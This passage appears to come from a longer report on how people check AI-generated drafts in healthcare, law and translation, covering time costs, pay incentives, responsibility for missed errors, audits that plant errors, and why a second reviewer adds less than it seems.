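Drafts may not save enough time for better checking. Replies that started from a draft took 24 seconds less in New York, while writing a reason took Tao's students about 22 seconds per suggestion. The tasks are very different, but a remedy that takes that long could use up nearly all the time that drafting saves. A manager who has already filled that time with extra appointments can't also use it for review.

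Some doctors expect this kind of pressure. *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, from MDDUS, a British organisation that indemnifies doctors, reports a survey on digital care. Among doctors who thought digital care could harm their practice, 77% were concerned about unrealistic expectations of speed and 74% about inaccurate AI advice. These percentages leave out doctors who expected no harm, so they don't show how common the concerns are in the profession.

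Translators paid by the word earn less per hour when they check carefully. Suppose a translator earns €36 an hour by post-editing 900 words at €0.04 each. If comparing every sentence with the source slows them to 700 words, they earn €28, losing €8 an hour on a check that mainly benefits the client. Paying by the hour, or adding a fee for the check, would move this cost to the client. Lawyers who bill by the hour are better placed, because Formal Opinion 512 allows them to charge for time spent reviewing a draft.

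Clients often choose machine translation because their budgets are tight. The introduction to ISO's 2017 standard describes machine translation as a solution for projects with a very short deadline or a reduced budget. A client in that position is unlikely to pay for a slow comparison with the source unless someone points out which mistakes would have serious consequences.

Reviewers also need the source material. A post-editor needs the original text, and a lawyer needs the judgments that a draft cites. For a note drafted from a consultation, the source is the conversation. A commentary in Medical Xpress (2024) warns that tired or inexperienced clinicians might trust the AI's summary over their own memory. A recording would let them check the summary against what was said. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests telling patients that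 the clinician will delete the recording after checking the notes, so the recording should still exist during the review. Under the same guidance, clinicians should check every note soon enough for a "meaningful review".

Finally, the reviewer must be able to reject the whole draft. Article 14 includes this power, but a translator who has agreed to a post-editing rate may have to retranslate a bad text for the same money. Agencies that train editors to keep as much of the draft as possible further discourage rejection. An agency could agree beforehand that an editor may return an unsuitable draft and receive the full translation rate.

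### Who should answer for a missed error

The first argument for holding the signer responsible is that they know more about the case. A doctor has met the patient and can see that a drafted treatment is unsuitable, while the software company may never learn that the patient exists. The signer is also the last person who can stop the error. If someone else bore the whole loss, the signer would have less reason to check the draft. Holding the signer responsible also gives a harmed patient one identifiable person to complain to, instead of a hospital, a software company and a model developer who blame one another.

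Professional bodies mostly hold the person who signs responsible. Medical Protection (2026), which advises and indemnifies doctors, tells them they are responsible for making sure software-written notes are accurate and don't omit anything relevant. FSMB holds the physician "ultimately responsible". It also explains that state medical boards regulate physicians and have no power over the tools. The boards' guidance would therefore put the duty on physicians even if a badly designed tool were the main cause of an error.

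The argument for moving responsibility to whoever designs the workflow is that they control the conditions of review. The employer chooses the tool, sets the number of drafts and decides how long people have to review them. It can also compare thousands of drafts, whereas a single doctor sees too few errors to know how often the tool fails or how many failures they miss. If 15 of 20 doctors miss the same dangerous mistake, disciplining one of them will do little to protect later patients.

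Regulators sometimes rely on the signer's review when deciding how to treat a tool. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, Britain's medicines regulator has confirmed that software does not count as a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises consultations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. Critics object that this leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. If doctors miss many of the errors, the tool is exempt from stricter rules because of a safeguard that doesn't work very well. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

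Neither argument justifies putting all the responsibility on one party. A lawyer who has a database and a free afternoon but doesn't look up a cited case should be held responsible. A hospital that gives a doctor 45 seconds for a 90-second check should be held responsible for the errors the doctor misses, even though the doctor's name is on the reply. In less clear cases, it would help to know how other competent reviewers perform under the same conditions. If one in 20 misses a planted error, the individual is probably the problem, but if 15 in 20 miss it, the employer should look at the workload, the interface and whether staff know enough to do the task.

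This division is based on what would reduce errors, and courts and regulators may not follow it. In Britain, the Professional Standards Authority's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists responsibility for a harmful AI recommendation as an open question and describes the guidance for health and care professionals as limited. Until that changes, someone who signs drafts under conditions that make proper checking impossible would be wise to report those conditions to their employer in writing.

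### When to work without a draft

A draft that people usually discard costs time. Let *T* be the time it takes to write a text alone, *R* the time to read and check a draft, and *q* the share of drafts that the reviewer discards and replaces. Even if the other drafts need no editing, using drafts saves time only when

*R* < (1 − *q*) × *T*.

Staff in New York chose the draft about 20% of the time, so *q* was roughly 0.8. At that rate, for a reply that takes two minutes to write, reading and checking the draft would have to take less than 24 seconds to save time. A hospital could let staff request drafts instead of providing one for every message.

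Working without a draft also makes sense when much of the value comes from deciding what to include, as with the reply to the woman with nausea. It makes sense too for novels, advertisements, and labels that will be used to test a model.

The comparison of subject experts and translators suggested that someone who couldn't have written a text is poorly placed to approve it. Taking away the draft would not help such a reviewer much, so the text should go to someone who knows the subject.

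Doing some work unaided also helps professionals keep the skills they need to recognise a wrong draft. FSMB warns that over-reliance on AI can erode physicians' skills. Unaided work also shows how often people make the same errors without a machine, which an employer needs to know before blaming the drafts.

### When to form a view first

Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's may lead people to reject right suggestions as well as wrong ones. Committing first is therefore most useful when following a wrong suggestion would do much more harm than missing a right one, and when the person knows enough to reach a sound answer alone.

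The step should also be short. Besides the diagnosis and main treatment, a doctor could write down anything the drafted note must not leave out, such as an allergy. A lawyer could write one sentence on what a contract clause has to achieve. A post-editor could translate only the terms and negations that a safety warning depends on. None of the experiments described earlier tested a checklist like this on AI drafts, so an employer who adopts one should measure whether it works.

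### How to audit with planted errors

An employer can estimate undercorrection by occasionally planting an error in a draft and recording whether the reviewer fixes it. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The software must hold back every draft with a planted error after approval, so that no patient or client receives it.

The planted errors should resemble those the tool makes, including omissions, and should be rare enough that reviewers don't start expecting them. If a department handles 3,000 drafts a month, planting an error in 1% of them gives 30 tests. If reviewers miss ten, the estimated undercorrection is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 53%. Even if they catch all 30, they could still be missing roughly one error in ten.

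These numbers are far too small to rank individuals. If everyone misses a third of errors and each person meets three planted ones, about a quarter of the staff will miss at least two by chance. Using the results for discipline would also encourage people to reject anything doubtful. It would be fairer to tell staff that the audit exists, show them what they missed soon afterwards, and use the combined results to change the workflow. People may check more carefully once they know about the audit, which is good for patients, but the results could then overstate how well they checked before it.

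Planted errors can be used to estimate only *m*. Estimating *o* requires checking a sample of the sound drafts that reviewers changed. Estimating *e* requires comparing a sample of untouched drafts with the source, preferably after writing down what the text should contain. For consultation notes, this may conflict with deleting the recording as soon as the clinician approves the note. A hospital that wants to audit its notes would need to keep a sample of recordings for longer and tell patients it is doing so.

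### Why a second reviewer may add little

A second signature seems to promise a large improvement. If each reviewer misses two-thirds of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only four-ninths, or 44%. But reviewers who see the same draft are likely to miss the same things. Suppose a third of the errors are easy, and each reviewer misses 20% of those, while the rest read so fluently that each reviewer misses 90%. Each reviewer still misses two-thirds overall, but together they do worse than the simple calculation suggests:

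| | Errors left out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 33 |
| Two reviewers whose misses are unrelated | 22 |
| Two reviewers who find the same errors hard | 28 |

The second reviewer removes about six errors instead of 11, even though the two reviewers never speak to each other. If the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the text, they may check less and remove even fewer. They can also add errors of their own.

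Agreement between two reviewers is weak evidence that a draft has no errors, because both may have missed the same one. In Pakull's study, two clinicians rated each report separately and agreed almost perfectly about critical errors, but much of that agreement came from the many paragraphs in which neither saw a problem.

Article 14 requires two people to separately verify certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Two people who check separately but start from the same proposed match could still make the same mistake.

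A second reviewer would be more independent if they started from the source, without seeing the draft or the first reviewer's changes. They could write down the diagnosis and dose from the patient's chart, or translate the safety warning again from the original, and then compare the result with the signed version. Doing this for a whole document would take about as much work as writing it again, so it is practical mainly for the few passages where an error would do serious harm.
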